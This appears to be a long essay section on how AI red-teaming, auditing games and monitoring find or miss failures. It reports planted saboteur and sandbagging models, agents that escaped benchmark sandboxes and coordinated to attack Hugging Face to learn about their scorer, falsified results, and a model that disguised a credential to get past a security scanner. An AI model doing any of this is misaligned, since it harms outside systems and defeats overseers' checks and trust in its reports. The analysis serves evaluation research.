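The Petri rows are close to a comparison of a lure search and an open-ended one on the same targets. Petri, Anthropic's automated auditor, ran with its default seed instructions, many of which give the target an opportunity for high-stakes sabotage. When the investigator received summaries of the 50 most worrying conversations, its overall success rate fell slightly, to 30.9%, but it found a different set of flaws.

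This is partly because the summaries changed what the investigator looked for. Agents that read them questioned the target about a third as often as agents that didn't. Half of the agents with summaries used their questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which agents without them hardly ever raised. But the lures can't fully explain the better result on models that agree with users, because Petri also holds longer conversations, which give a model more chances to give in.

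The most successful tools generated variety. In one, a helper model wrote up to 100 different prompts at a time, and the investigator read the results. Three versions of this tool had success rates between 51.6% and 58.0%. When the investigator had to use the same techniques without a helper, it did no better than with chat alone. One of those techniques was text completion, which the investigator never used in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

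Finding evidence also didn't guarantee a correct answer. One model had a planted tendency to become more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the investigators mistook it for flattery.

### The saboteur audit

These games tested separate agents and tools, not the audit a company carries out before releasing a model. In January 2026, Anthropic tested a lightweight version of its own audit. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two benign ones.

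All five came from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with knowledge of the company's internal code. To make a saboteur, the researchers instructed this model to sabotage real internal tasks and recorded what it did. They then removed the instructions and the secret planning from the records and used the rest as training data. The resulting saboteurs deleted data, broke code and gave unhelpful answers. They were "overt", meaning the researchers had not trained them to evade an audit.

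The audit used the same Petri settings as a real one, with about 700 seed instructions and about 2,100 transcripts. Sam Bowman, who plays a similar part in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

| Model | Automated audit alone | Human auditor's estimate that it is a saboteur |
|---|---|---|
| Benign: internal knowledge only | No clear sign of sabotage | Below 50% |
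| Benign: also trained on documents derived from Claude's constitution | No clear sign of sabotage | Below 50% |
| Saboteur: subtle instructions, coding and questions | Missed | Above 97% |
| Saboteur: subtle instructions, coding, plus documents supplying a motive | Missed | Above 97% |
| Saboteur: instructions to do maximum damage, coding | Caught | Above 97% |

Bowman identified all five models correctly. The automated audit on its own caught only the most destructive saboteur, although it had collected clear evidence against the other two. Its summaries and scores for individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but the program lost this evidence when it combined thousands of transcripts into one report and a set of average scores.

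A small calculation shows how. Let q be the share of transcripts that contain clear sabotage, s their average score for misbehaviour and b the average score of the rest. The model's overall average is then

(1 − q) × b + q × s.

Suppose a saboteur commits clear sabotage in 1% of its transcripts, which score 9 out of 10, and averages 2 in the rest. Its overall average is 2.07. A benign model that is slightly erratic everywhere might average 2.1 and look worse. The two benign models in this audit were erratic and misbehaved considerably more than Anthropic's released version of Sonnet 4.5. Average scores alone would have distinguished all three saboteurs from that version.

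Bowman found the missing evidence by reading the transcripts that scored highest for misbehaviour and those that scored high for bizarre behaviour. Software can sort the transcripts, but somebody still has to judge them, because some transcript will rank worst even when the model is benign. One of the benign models, acting as a monitor, had written a clearly false and misleading report. Bowman looked for more clear cases of sabotage by that model, found none and kept the estimate below 50%.

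Two of the transcripts show how a judge's criteria affect which failures it catches. In one, a saboteur had to repair a safety monitor that kept running out of memory and crashing. The saboteur made the monitor's detection functions return nothing and reported that the problem was fixed. The monitor would no longer crash, so a judge that checked only for crashes would pass the repair. In the other, an unauthorized employee pressed a saboteur to release a model outside the company. The saboteur refused, as a well-behaved model would. But in its private reasoning, it mentioned a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic and considered that refusing might give it more freedom to pursue that goal later. A judge that looked only at actions would have recorded no failure.

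The sabotaging models were easier to catch than the researchers intended, because they also sabotaged some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic. But the auditing agent got clear examples of sabotage even from models that sabotaged less than 1% of ordinary coding tests.

The result doesn't extend to a saboteur whose every action looks like an honest mistake. No single transcript would expose such a model, so an auditor may have to compare its average performance with what it ought to achieve, even though averages hide rare, blatant sabotage. Treutlein and colleagues had not seen their automated agents make such comparisons effectively.

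### When the flaw looks like weakness

The UK's AI Security Institute built an auditing game to study this harder problem. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained models to underperform on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. A second team, without the password, had to work out which models had been trained this way.

The score with the password shows what the model can do. Subtracting the score without the password gives the regret relative to the model's own ability. The rules required a difference of at least 10 percentage points on at least one test.

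The main game had two underperforming models and three benign ones, which the first team had given distracting habits such as overusing double negatives. After up to 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying prompts and measuring internal activity, the auditors classified one of the five correctly. They missed one underperformer and flagged all three benign models. In a second phase, they could also train the models, and they classified two of the five correctly. A team that flagged every model without examining any would have matched that score and found both underperformers. Coverage is therefore meaningful only alongside the number of false alarms.

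Ordinary questioning failed partly because the underperformers had learned to imitate a weaker model's real answers, so their mistakes looked natural. Training on a single correct example of the test task was more effective, restoring every underperformer to full performance. But it sometimes improved the benign models as well, so an improvement alone did not prove that a model had the flaw.

### Are planted flaws like natural ones?

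This matters for real models only if auditors find planted flaws about as easily as natural ones, and there is good reason to doubt that they do.

Researchers usually plant a flaw by training a finished model further on examples of it. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models given this kind of narrow training. The training changed their internal activity so distinctively that exaggerating the change often revealed the subject of the training. A flaw that emerged gradually from a model's whole training might leave no such trace.

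Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this concern in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Tools that read a model's internal activity still detected the quirk much more easily with some methods than with others. The most realistic method, which worked the quirk into part of the model's original training data, often made it harder to find. Quirks that a model picked up by imitating another model that had them were generally much harder still to find. A tool's success on conventionally planted flaws may therefore overstate how well it would do on natural ones.

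But planting can also make a flaw harder to find, by damaging the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 published models with hidden rules for decisions such as whether to buy a car. Planting the rules had cut the models' conversation score to 85.7% of the original and the naturalness score of their written reasoning to 46.7%. Wang and colleagues then planted the same rules with a gentler method. One of the nine tools they tried, which translates a model's intermediate computation into words, improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. They saw a similar pattern in 19 of the models with planted quirks from *The Model Organism Lottery*.

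The two studies are compatible, because a model can keep its general abilities and still carry obvious traces of narrow training. They also show that the difficulty of an auditing game depends heavily on how the target was built. Both studies mainly concern tools that read a model's internals, but the 56 models with planted flaws show a similar effect when most of the tools rely on conversation. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned their flaws from documents, and in 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned them from demonstrations and had stronger training in concealment. Both groups had the same 14 flaws.

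For hidden underperformance, it is unclear even whether planted failures are easier or harder to catch than real ones. Taylor and colleagues note that their models never had to reason about whether to hold back, so there was no written reasoning to expose them. A real model that worked out such a strategy for itself might be easier to catch because it would have to reason about it, or harder if it adapted to the auditors' methods.

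Researchers who plant flaws acknowledge the problem. Anthropic replies that nobody could measure coverage without the known answer that a planted flaw provides. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues defend the hidden objective as realistic, since real models do learn to flatter users by exploiting the biases of reward models. *AuditBench* recommends testing each method on models trained in many different ways, because nobody knows which will best resemble future models. That helps with flaws that are too easy or too hard to find, but not with flaws nobody thought to plant.

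A planted flaw that an audit misses is therefore better evidence than one it finds. The automated audit missed two saboteurs that sometimes stated their intentions openly, and there is little reason to think it would have done better with natural saboteurs that were more discreet. But finding 7 of 10 planted behaviours doesn't show that the breadth-first agent finds 70% of the flaws in a real model. It also found unplanted behaviour in Claude 4, but nobody knows how much it missed.

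Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues scanned 11,060 of the investigators' transcripts for behaviour they hadn't planted in the 56 models and found a flaw. In about a fifth of a sample, the model had continued past the end of its answer and written the user's next message. The cause was a mistake in the data for one kind of concealment training, where about 11% of the examples ended with a user's message instead of the model's reply. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated their experiments. The original scoring had counted only planted flaws, so an investigator that reported this one would have received no credit.

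## Deployed systems: what testing had not found

Failures in deployed systems occur naturally, unlike flaws that researchers plant in a model, which are fully known but may not resemble natural ones. However, people hear about deployed failures only when someone notices and reports them. Many of these systems were tested extensively before deployment, so for each failure we can ask which attacker objective would have led a tester to it.

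### Two laboratories test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models and published the results in August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 alongside four of its own models. Its tests covered jailbreaks, invented facts, scheming and the instruction hierarchy, which determines whose instructions a model follows when a developer and a user disagree. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* lists sycophancy, whistleblowing, self-preservation and help with misuse among the problems the companies looked for. Some of Anthropic's tests covered subjects that OpenAI considered specialised, such as bizarre behaviour and spirituality.

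Both companies therefore used a mix of objectives. Tests for jailbreaks and misuse belong to the harm objective, and tests for self-preservation need a lure. Tests for invented facts come close to a degradation objective, because they measure how badly a model answers questions.

OpenAI and Anthropic both tested OpenAI's models, and o3 did well in both sets of tests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were easier to jailbreak in OpenAI's tests, and Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that they were also more willing to help with misuse in Anthropic's, for example by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. The results differ for o4-mini, which strongly resisted OpenAI's jailbreaks but was among the models more willing to help with misuse in Anthropic's scenarios. Both tests had a harm objective, so the difference probably comes from the situations or the judges.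 OpenAI disguised 60 forbidden questions in about 20 ways each, while Anthropic simulated whole scenarios.

This is only a rough natural experiment, because the companies changed the situations, the judges and the objectives at once. OpenAI warns against sweeping conclusions for similar reasons. Some of its tests also favoured Claude, because a test built from one model's failures can easily miss another's. Human red-teamers had found conversations that made OpenAI's models break a developer's instructions, and the company replayed those conversations word for word to the other models. Claude did slightly better than o3, as OpenAI expected from attacks designed for its own models.

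The judge distorted the results in a different way. On the 60 disguised questions, Claude scored slightly below OpenAI's reasoning models, but when OpenAI's researchers read the replies, they attributed most of the gap to grading errors. In one case, a landlord who disliked babies and disabled people asked what to tell prospective tenants. The judge passed a blunt refusal from Sonnet 4 but failed Opus 4 for recommending lawful criteria that apply equally to everyone.

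OpenAI's measure was especially sensitive to such errors because it averages only the worst tenth of the replies. Suppose a model gives 1,200 harmless replies and the grader wrongly gives 5% of them the maximum score for harm. If the worst tenth is taken from all the replies together, it contains 120 replies, including all 60 that were misgraded, so the model scores 0.5 when it should score 1.

Claude also resisted some attacks translated into little-used languages, apparently because it didn't understand those languages. This lack of ability was again counted as safety, and the same attacks could work on a later model that can read them.

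The Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions designed to expose invented facts, and their accuracy was still low when they did answer. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but invented facts more often. Which behaviour is better depends on how answers are scored. Suppose one model answers 30 of 100 questions and gets 15 right, while another answers 90 and gets 40 right. The second gives more than twice as many correct answers, but it makes 50 mistakes compared with the first model's 15.

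In a few runs, two objectives would have led to opposite verdicts. One developer instructed the model to speak only in poems, and the user then described a friend's severe allergic reaction. Every model dropped the poetry and gave direct medical advice. That broke the instruction, but OpenAI rightly regards it as a success for safety. In another run, Opus 4 recognised an attempt to extract a password and correctly reasoned that it should return nothing, but it still caused the listed harm by printing the password in its explanation.

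OpenAI concluded that the weaknesses Anthropic found largely matched its own research priorities. The exercise is therefore better evidence of how results vary with the test than of failures nobody had suspected. OpenAI's four categories did not include agents cooperating without permission, which became a serious problem the following year.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into software through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. Some of the agents escaped their isolated environments and broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

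METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the attackers ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

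The attack grew out of attempts to cheat. Many agents had tasks that nobody could complete through the specified weakness. Within hours they had found another way to produce the correct flags, but they had read the benchmark's paper and believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags. They hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and passed.

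OpenAI's technical report describes the motive as finding or stealing solutions, but METR concludes that learning about the scorer mattered more. Greenblatt (2026), a co-investigator from Redwood Research, reports that learning about the scorer was the most common reason in the agents' written reasoning, though some also wanted solutions. METR's account fits the evidence better because it explains why agents that already had their flags kept going.

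METR's evidence about motive has weaknesses, however. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and couldn't run the main model. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read most of the transcripts, and found that it often adopted the agents' point of view uncritically. In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, readers objected that OpenAI had set the scope and could redact the report. METR says it made some drafting decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators, but it stands by its conclusions.

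There had been warning signs before July. In May, agents in training began leaving notes for each other in a shared software store, and an internal team noticed some of this. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run didn't need to stop. After an outage in early July, the company closed one weakness and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face. The company detected suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after that attack ended.

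### What a test would have had to contain

ExploitGym counts solved tasks, so an attacker with a degradation objective would look for tasks that agents fail. This search would have led to most of the tasks discussed on the message board. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among them. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. But the attacker would have recorded only a score of zero, which an honest agent also gets on an impossible task.

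Searching for regret would have done worse, because it discards impossible tasks just as it discards sealed mazes. Such tasks are a poor test of competence, but they give an agent a strong reason to cheat. Using the scorer to calculate the best possible return wouldn't have helped either, because the scorer would have accepted a flag obtained by cheating, and an agent that honestly gave up would then have had high regret.

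To catch this failure, a harm test would have needed to list "breaks into systems outside the task" as a harm and use a judge that examined everything the agent did. Asking the models to attack Hugging Face would have tested only whether they refuse a malicious user.

After the incident, OpenAI built a test that measures how often models compromise infrastructure outside their task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall to less than 1% of its original level when models had the tools and instructions from Codex, OpenAI's coding product. A harm test run only under product conditions might therefore have found very little, even though the same models remained dangerous in the research environment.

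A lure test would have needed a task agents couldn't solve honestly, a scorer they might try to deceive, plenty of time and a way to reach other agents. *ImpossibleBench* had already used impossible tasks as a lure in 2025. Time mattered because agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the message board.

The presence of other agents made a large difference to whether an agent joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and if that means at least 20,000, no more than 3.5% joined. But more than 90% of the 533 agents that METR counted as already active on the board joined. Testing each agent alone would have missed this effect, which resembles the copying of cheats that Vaid found.

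The choice of bait would also have depended on what the evaluator thought motivated the agents. An evaluator who expected them to steal answers might have left an answer file within reach, and agents that already had their flags might have ignored it.

These ingredients are easier to list in hindsight. One of METR's investigators admits in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* to not having expected it, and it would be unfair to demand a test for agents' mistaken beliefs about a scorer. It is fairer to judge the testing only by what people at OpenAI had seen by 7 July. They had seen agents leave each other notes and get past restrictions on their environment, and ExploitGym's creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible. That was enough to justify testing several agents together on impossible tasks, with shared storage and a judge watching for broken rules. Such a test could have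 shown that something was wrong without predicting an attack on Hugging Face.

However, not everyone had this information. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents had not grasped the significance of the messages. This was partly a failure to pass on what earlier runs had revealed, which no choice of attacker objective would have fixed.

### Failures in monitored internal use

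OpenAI had already found other failures by watching a model during limited internal use. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the model, which was designed to work alone for very long periods and had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. It behaved in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not captured, and the company paused access to it.

In one case, the model was working on a public benchmark for training small language models quickly. OpenAI told it to post its results only to the company's internal chat, but the benchmark's instructions were to publish them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions on its environment and then published the results. Earlier models had given up on that step. Their clean record therefore reflected limited persistence and ability, and didn't show that they would have obeyed the restriction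 if able to get around it.

In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked it, the model disguised a credential to get past it, openly stating that purpose. OpenAI points out that each step in such a run can look acceptable on its own. A harm judge that rates one action at a time could pass every step, so OpenAI built a monitor that reviews the whole run and can pause it.

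A degradation test would probably have missed both cases, because the model was doing its task well. In the first case, it improved on the benchmark's training method. A lure test could have caught the second case if it had left private solutions behind a barrier and run long enough for the model to keep trying.

OpenAI then turned the observed failures into new tests. It reports that improvement on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use, which is good evidence that the tests were relevant. It had also seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since it began restoring access several weeks earlier.

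That statement appeared on 20 July, the day OpenAI told Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents had probably been responsible for the attack. The two announcements are consistent because the first concerned monitored use of one model, while the attack came from research evaluations, where OpenAI had monitored much less of the written reasoning. The clean record in monitored traffic was therefore not evidence about unmonitored traffic.

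### Four ways of measuring alignment

By December, OpenAI had set out its approach more fully in *How we measure alignment* (2026). It describes fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and internal use, simulated deployment, and adversarial auditing, in which an auditor actively tries to expose misalignment. It also discusses whether fixed-test results carry over to real use and how evaluation awareness limits those tests. OpenAI's experience earlier that year shows that the other methods also have limits.

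Monitoring during training can miss a serious change if it tracks only an overall rate. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs that produced the main attacking model, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed fairly constant, but the more serious kind, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to, had risen sharply.

The same review found that agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks as training went on. In one exercise, an agent had to give a social media post a particular timestamp, but the interface provided no way to set one. The agent gave itself administrator rights and changed the time, and the training program rewarded this. OpenAI had accidentally created an opportunity to misbehave, and the reward encouraged the agent to take similar opportunities.

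Simulated deployment has a different weakness. OpenAI cautions that replaying a situation in which its long-running model misbehaved doesn't always reproduce the misconduct, because the model behaves partly at random and the reconstruction is imperfect. If a model that hasn't improved would repeat an action in half of all replays, a single replay has a 50% chance of being clean. Before restoring access to the long-running model, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which it had misbehaved. The new monitor caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, though, the model explored other machines assigned to the employee it was working for and tried unsuccessfully to get into colleagues' machines, all without a good reason.

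Monitoring of internal use depends on what the monitors can detect and which traffic they cover. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that starts with probes that read a model's internal activity, followed by a reviewing model, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation. People then decide how to respond. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic and red-teams the monitors.

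Recorded incidents are convenient for testing a monitoring system because the right answer is known, but they can't show how the system handles a new kind of failure. OpenAI says that its current monitoring of written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI developed this monitoring with knowledge of the incident, so a miss would have been surprising.

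Adversarial auditing is the method best suited to finding failures that nobody has listed, and OpenAI plans to use it for this. But an audit can collect evidence of a failure and still miss it, as Anthropic's automated audit did with two of its three planted saboteurs. Outsiders may soon know more about how well OpenAI's methods work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published in November, describes a six-week study of how well the company's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

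### Failures that nobody counts

Observation shows what agents do when the consequences are real. The agents attacked Hugging Face on their own initiative, without an auditor writing the first lines of their reasoning or staging a grievance. Their behaviour is therefore stronger evidence against the objection that such actions are just role-play than another simulated scenario could provide, although the agents were still trying to pass a test.

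But observation doesn't reveal how many failures went unnoticed. METR's automated search found 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which agents had falsified some recorded results of their actions. It missed at least one case that the investigators knew about. The falsifications it found were small, obvious experiments. More skilful ones would have been harder to find, so the agents' tampering could have lowered the count.

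In principle, two independent reviews of the same traffic can give an estimate of the total number of failures. If one review finds *a* failures, the other finds *b*, and *m* appear in both, the total is roughly *ab/m*. With 30 and 20 failures and 10 in common, the estimate is 60, of which the reviews have found 40 and missed 20. But two monitors built on similar language models would tend to detect the same failures. If that raised the overlap to 15, the estimate would fall to 40 and the reviews would seem to have missed only 5. Failures that neither monitor can detect would not affect the estimate.

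Disclosure is selective as well. In September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a voluntary process for publishing such cases, along with six reports from the previous six months. A company that monitors more closely or publishes more readily will appear to have more failures, so comparing companies by their published incidents could penalise the more open ones.

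Comparing successive models is also difficult because developers keep changing the tests. OpenAI said in 2025 that it continually makes its tests harder and moves on from those that models pass perfectly, and in 2026 it added new ones based on incidents. This makes sense for finding failures, but a rising failure rate may reflect harder tests, and a falling one may reflect training on known cases. Separating these effects would require running the old and new tests on both the old and new models. That is no longer straightforward for the main model in the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI has deactivated it and restricted its own researchers' access.

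## Choosing and combining objectives in an evaluation

Before releasing the invoicing agent, its developer might want to tell customers that it copes with misleading logs, that it won't hand over passwords, or that it doesn't cheat when cheating is easy. Testing each claim requires an attacker with a different objective, and a clean result against one attacker is little evidence for the other two claims. The developer should therefore write down the claim before choosing the attacker's objective.

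| Claim | Attacker objective | What it means if the search finds nothing | Common error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent does its job under difficult conditions | Degradation, preferably scored as regret on tasks that people have solved | The agent stayed close to the best known result in the situations this attacker could build | Counting impossible tasks as failures, or trusting a reward that the agent can fake |
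| People can't misuse the agent | Harm | This attacker, with this budget, got nothing that the judge recognised as a listed harm | Counting inability or blanket refusal as resistance |
| Outsiders can't hijack the agent while it works | Harm, with a degradation judge on the same runs | The agent ignored the attacker's instructions and finished the user's work | Reporting attack success without the share of user tasks completed |
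| The agent doesn't pursue unwanted goals | Lure | The agent passed up the openings it noticed, for the goals the designer had in mind | Counting unnoticed openings, or tests the agent recognised, as good behaviour |

The last claim is the hardest to support because nobody can list every unwanted goal. A developer would do better to make a narrower claim, for example that the agent didn't fake test results in 30 kinds of repair job.

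### How much a clean result is worth

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a way to calculate how far a clean result should change anyone's mind. Let q₁ be the probability that one trial of the test exposes a failure in an unsafe system, and q₀ the probability that it does so in an acceptable one. After n independent trials without a failure, the odds that the system is unsafe are the earlier odds multiplied by

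[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ.

Suppose an attack succeeds on an unsafe system with probability q₁ = 0.9 and on a safe one with probability q₀ = 0.1. A single failed attack then divides the odds that the system is unsafe by nine. If q₀ is 0.85, a failed attack reduces those odds by only a third, although the attacker is just as good at breaking unsafe systems. The success rate on unsafe systems therefore doesn't, by itself, show how informative the attacker is.

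The formula also shows why some tests are useless. If an attacker sets impossible tasks, good and bad agents both fail, and if it uses a lure that no agent notices, both pass. In either case q₁ equals q₀, so the result doesn't help distinguish good agents from bad ones.

To estimate q₁, an evaluator needs a system known to have the failure, and planting the flaw is a good way to get one. Estimating q₀ requires an acceptable system. Few developers measure either quantity. The estimate of q₁ will be too high if the real target detects that it is being tested and the system with the planted flaw did not.

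The amount of evidence needed before release depends on how bad a mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe system is L times as bad as delaying a safe one, release makes sense only when the odds that the system is unsafe are below 1/L. If L is 100 and the odds start out even, the evidence must favour safety by more than 100 to 1. With a fixed set of prompts, it takes 915 clean results to favour a failure rate of 0.5% over one of 1% by that much, and 9,204 to favour 0.05% over 0.1%. Three clean campaigns by the attacker with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1 would be enough, so for rare and serious failures a more discriminating attacker usually helps more than a longer list of prompts.

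These campaigns have to be independent. An expert who sends a hundred messages, adapting each to the last reply, has run only one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different person or random seed.

### Separate searches or one weighted score

Most developers want to make more than one of these claims. They could run a separate search for each objective, or a single search with a weighted score such as

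score = w₁D + w₂H + w₃G,

where D measures lost performance, H harm and G whether the agent took a lure. A single score gives one ranking and one budget, but it also needs an exchange rate between, say, an abandoned repair and a leaked password.

The larger problem is that the search favors whichever failure is easiest to cause. Suppose the three weights are equal and each measure runs from 0 to 1. Misleading log entries make the invoicing agent give up every time, so they score 0.33. An early version of a lure works in a tenth of runs and scores 0.03. A search that keeps its highest-scoring attempts will keep variations on the log entries and discard the lure before anyone can improve it. Multiplying w₃ by ten would make the two scores equal, but the weight would need to change again as soon as the lure improved.

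Wei and colleagues use a weighted sum over their six threat categories, which include reward hacking and deliberate underperformance. They also require coverage of the categories and a minimum level of variety. When they removed these requirements, the search repeated templates and left some categories uncovered. However, one success is enough to cover a category, and after that the sum again favours whatever is easiest.

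Multiplying the measures instead of adding them would be worse. The product is zero unless a single run fails in every way, so the search would look for a situation where the agent botches the repair, leaks the password and edits the test. Such situations are rare, and most serious failures don't combine all three.

It makes more sense to combine objectives across a whole set of results. Chen, Wen and Kirchner faced the same problem in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, where they had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten kinds of failure at once. They multiplied the share of failures that improved by the geometric mean of those improvements. Eliminating one failure and leaving the other nine unchanged scores 0.1, while reducing all ten by a fifth scores 0.2. A red-teamer could score a collection of findings in a similar way. Under this formula, a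 failure that gets much worse lowers the score no more than one that stays the same, so the researchers needed a separate check for failures that got worse.

An evaluation can also combine two objectives by using one as the goal and the other as a condition. For example, an attacker could look for the most harmful runs among those in which the agent still finishes the user's work. This avoids having to weight the objectives against each other, and it leads the search towards attacks that a user would be slow to notice.

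For most evaluations, the best arrangement is probably to run a separate search for each objective and have every judge evaluate every run. If the agent prints the password while following a false trail in the logs, the harm judge will record it even though the degradation attacker was only trying to waste the agent's time. The extra judging takes little compute compared with the runs. Shared judging doesn't replace a harm search, because nothing steers the degradation attacker towards harmful runs.

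### Splitting the budget

Separate searches share one budget. Suppose the developer can run 1,000 attempts, and that a degradation attempt succeeds 10% of the time and a lure 0.5% of the time. A rule that favors whichever attempts succeed most often would use nearly all of them on degradation and find about 100 failures, many of them alike. An equal split gives a 92% chance that the lure works at least once. Using 100 attempts on degradation and 900 on the lure raises that chance to 99%, and the degradation attacker is still almost certain to succeed at least once.

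Nobody knows these rates in advance, so a small pilot for each objective is worthwhile. If a pilot finds no failures, that objective should usually get more of the remaining budget, because a short run without failures is only weak evidence that failures are rare. But if the test also misses a deliberately planted flaw, more attempts would be wasted, and the money should go into redesigning the test.

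The damage a missed failure would do also matters. If a leaked password would be ten times as damaging as an abandoned repair, the developer needs stronger evidence before stopping the harm search.

### Estimating what is left

Part of the budget should go to a second, independent search under the same objective. If the two searches find n₁ and n₂ failures, with m in common, then n₁n₂/m estimates the total number of failures, as it does for two reviews of the same traffic. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals, and *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) notes that others have used it to count software faults.

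Kapoor and colleagues ran two jailbreak searches on Llama-3.1-8B, one guided by a judge's rating and the other by the probability of a harmful reply. The first succeeded in 56.9% of runs, the second in 58.9%, and both in 37.3%. The second search therefore broke about 66% (37.3/56.9) of the runs that the first broke. If it also broke 66% of all breakable runs, then about 90% of runs are breakable (58.9/0.66). The two searches together broke 78.4%, so they would have missed breakable runs amounting to about 12% of all runs.

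The calculation assumes that a failure found in one search is no more likely than any other to be found in the second. *Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* (2021) points out that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, since nobody observes the cases that every survey missed. In red-teaming the assumption is usually false because some failures are easier to find than others, whoever is looking.

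Suppose a system has 100 failures, and each of two searches finds 90% of the 50 easy ones and 10% of the 50 hard ones. Each search finds 50 failures, and on average 41 of these are the same. The estimated total is 50 × 50 / 41, or 61. Together the searches have found 59, so the evaluator concludes that two are left, when 41 are. The estimate also leaves out any failures that neither search can find, perhaps because both use the same judge.

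Kapoor and colleagues' other results suggest this happens. The same calculation gives 64% for Qwen2.5-7B and 76% for Mistral-7B, but in their test of 18 jailbreak templates, at least one template broke every request on both models. That test allowed far more attempts and used a different judge, so shared blind spots don't explain the whole gap. On Llama, a second pair of searches, which refined one prompt at a time, broke 54% and 50% of runs, with 38% in common. This gives an estimate of 71%, well below the 90% from the first pair. In these estimates, "breakable" means breakable by searches of this kind.

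The estimate can also be too high if the searches target different kinds of failure. Suppose a degradation search finds 30 failures, a lure search finds 20, and one run appears in both lists. The formula gives 600, but the overlap is small because the searches had different objectives. The method therefore needs two searches with the same objective but different means, such as different attackers, starting points and judges. Even then, an estimate based on a small overlap is unreliable, since one more shared failure in this example would halve it to 300.

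Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, estimate the probability that the next run will show a kind of failure that nobody has seen before. The classic estimate, from the statistician I. J. Good, is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of runs. If six kinds of failure have each appeared once in 1,000 runs, the chance of a new kind in the next run is about 0.6%. In simulations with known bugs, *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) found that this estimate is slightly too high on average, which is safer than being too low.

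A developer who checks the estimate after every run and stops when it looks good will sometimes stop on a lucky streak. Li and colleagues avoid this with a method based on betting. In simplified form, a gambler bets against the hypothesis that at least 1% of runs would show a new kind of failure. The gambler's money grows by up to 1% after each run without one and shrinks sharply after each run with one. If the hypothesis were true, the gambler would have at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting money. Reaching that amount takes at least 302 runs and is good evidence that the true figure is below 1%, no matter when the developer checks. The full method needs more runs because the probability of a new failure falls as testing goes on and the gambler doesn't know the best bet size.

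The basic version of the method requires tasks drawn at random from those the system will meet in use. Red-team attacks aren't such a sample, though an extension covers cases where the difference between testing and use is known. The method's bound is therefore better suited to ordinary traffic than to a determined attacker. It also covers only what the developer's judge counts as a failure, so it has to be worked out separately for each objective.

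### Whether repairs carry over

Developers usually fix the failures red-teamers find, and they would save a lot of work if fixing failures found under one objective also removed those found under another. Two Anthropic studies seem to disagree about how far fixes carry over even to other tests of the same kind.

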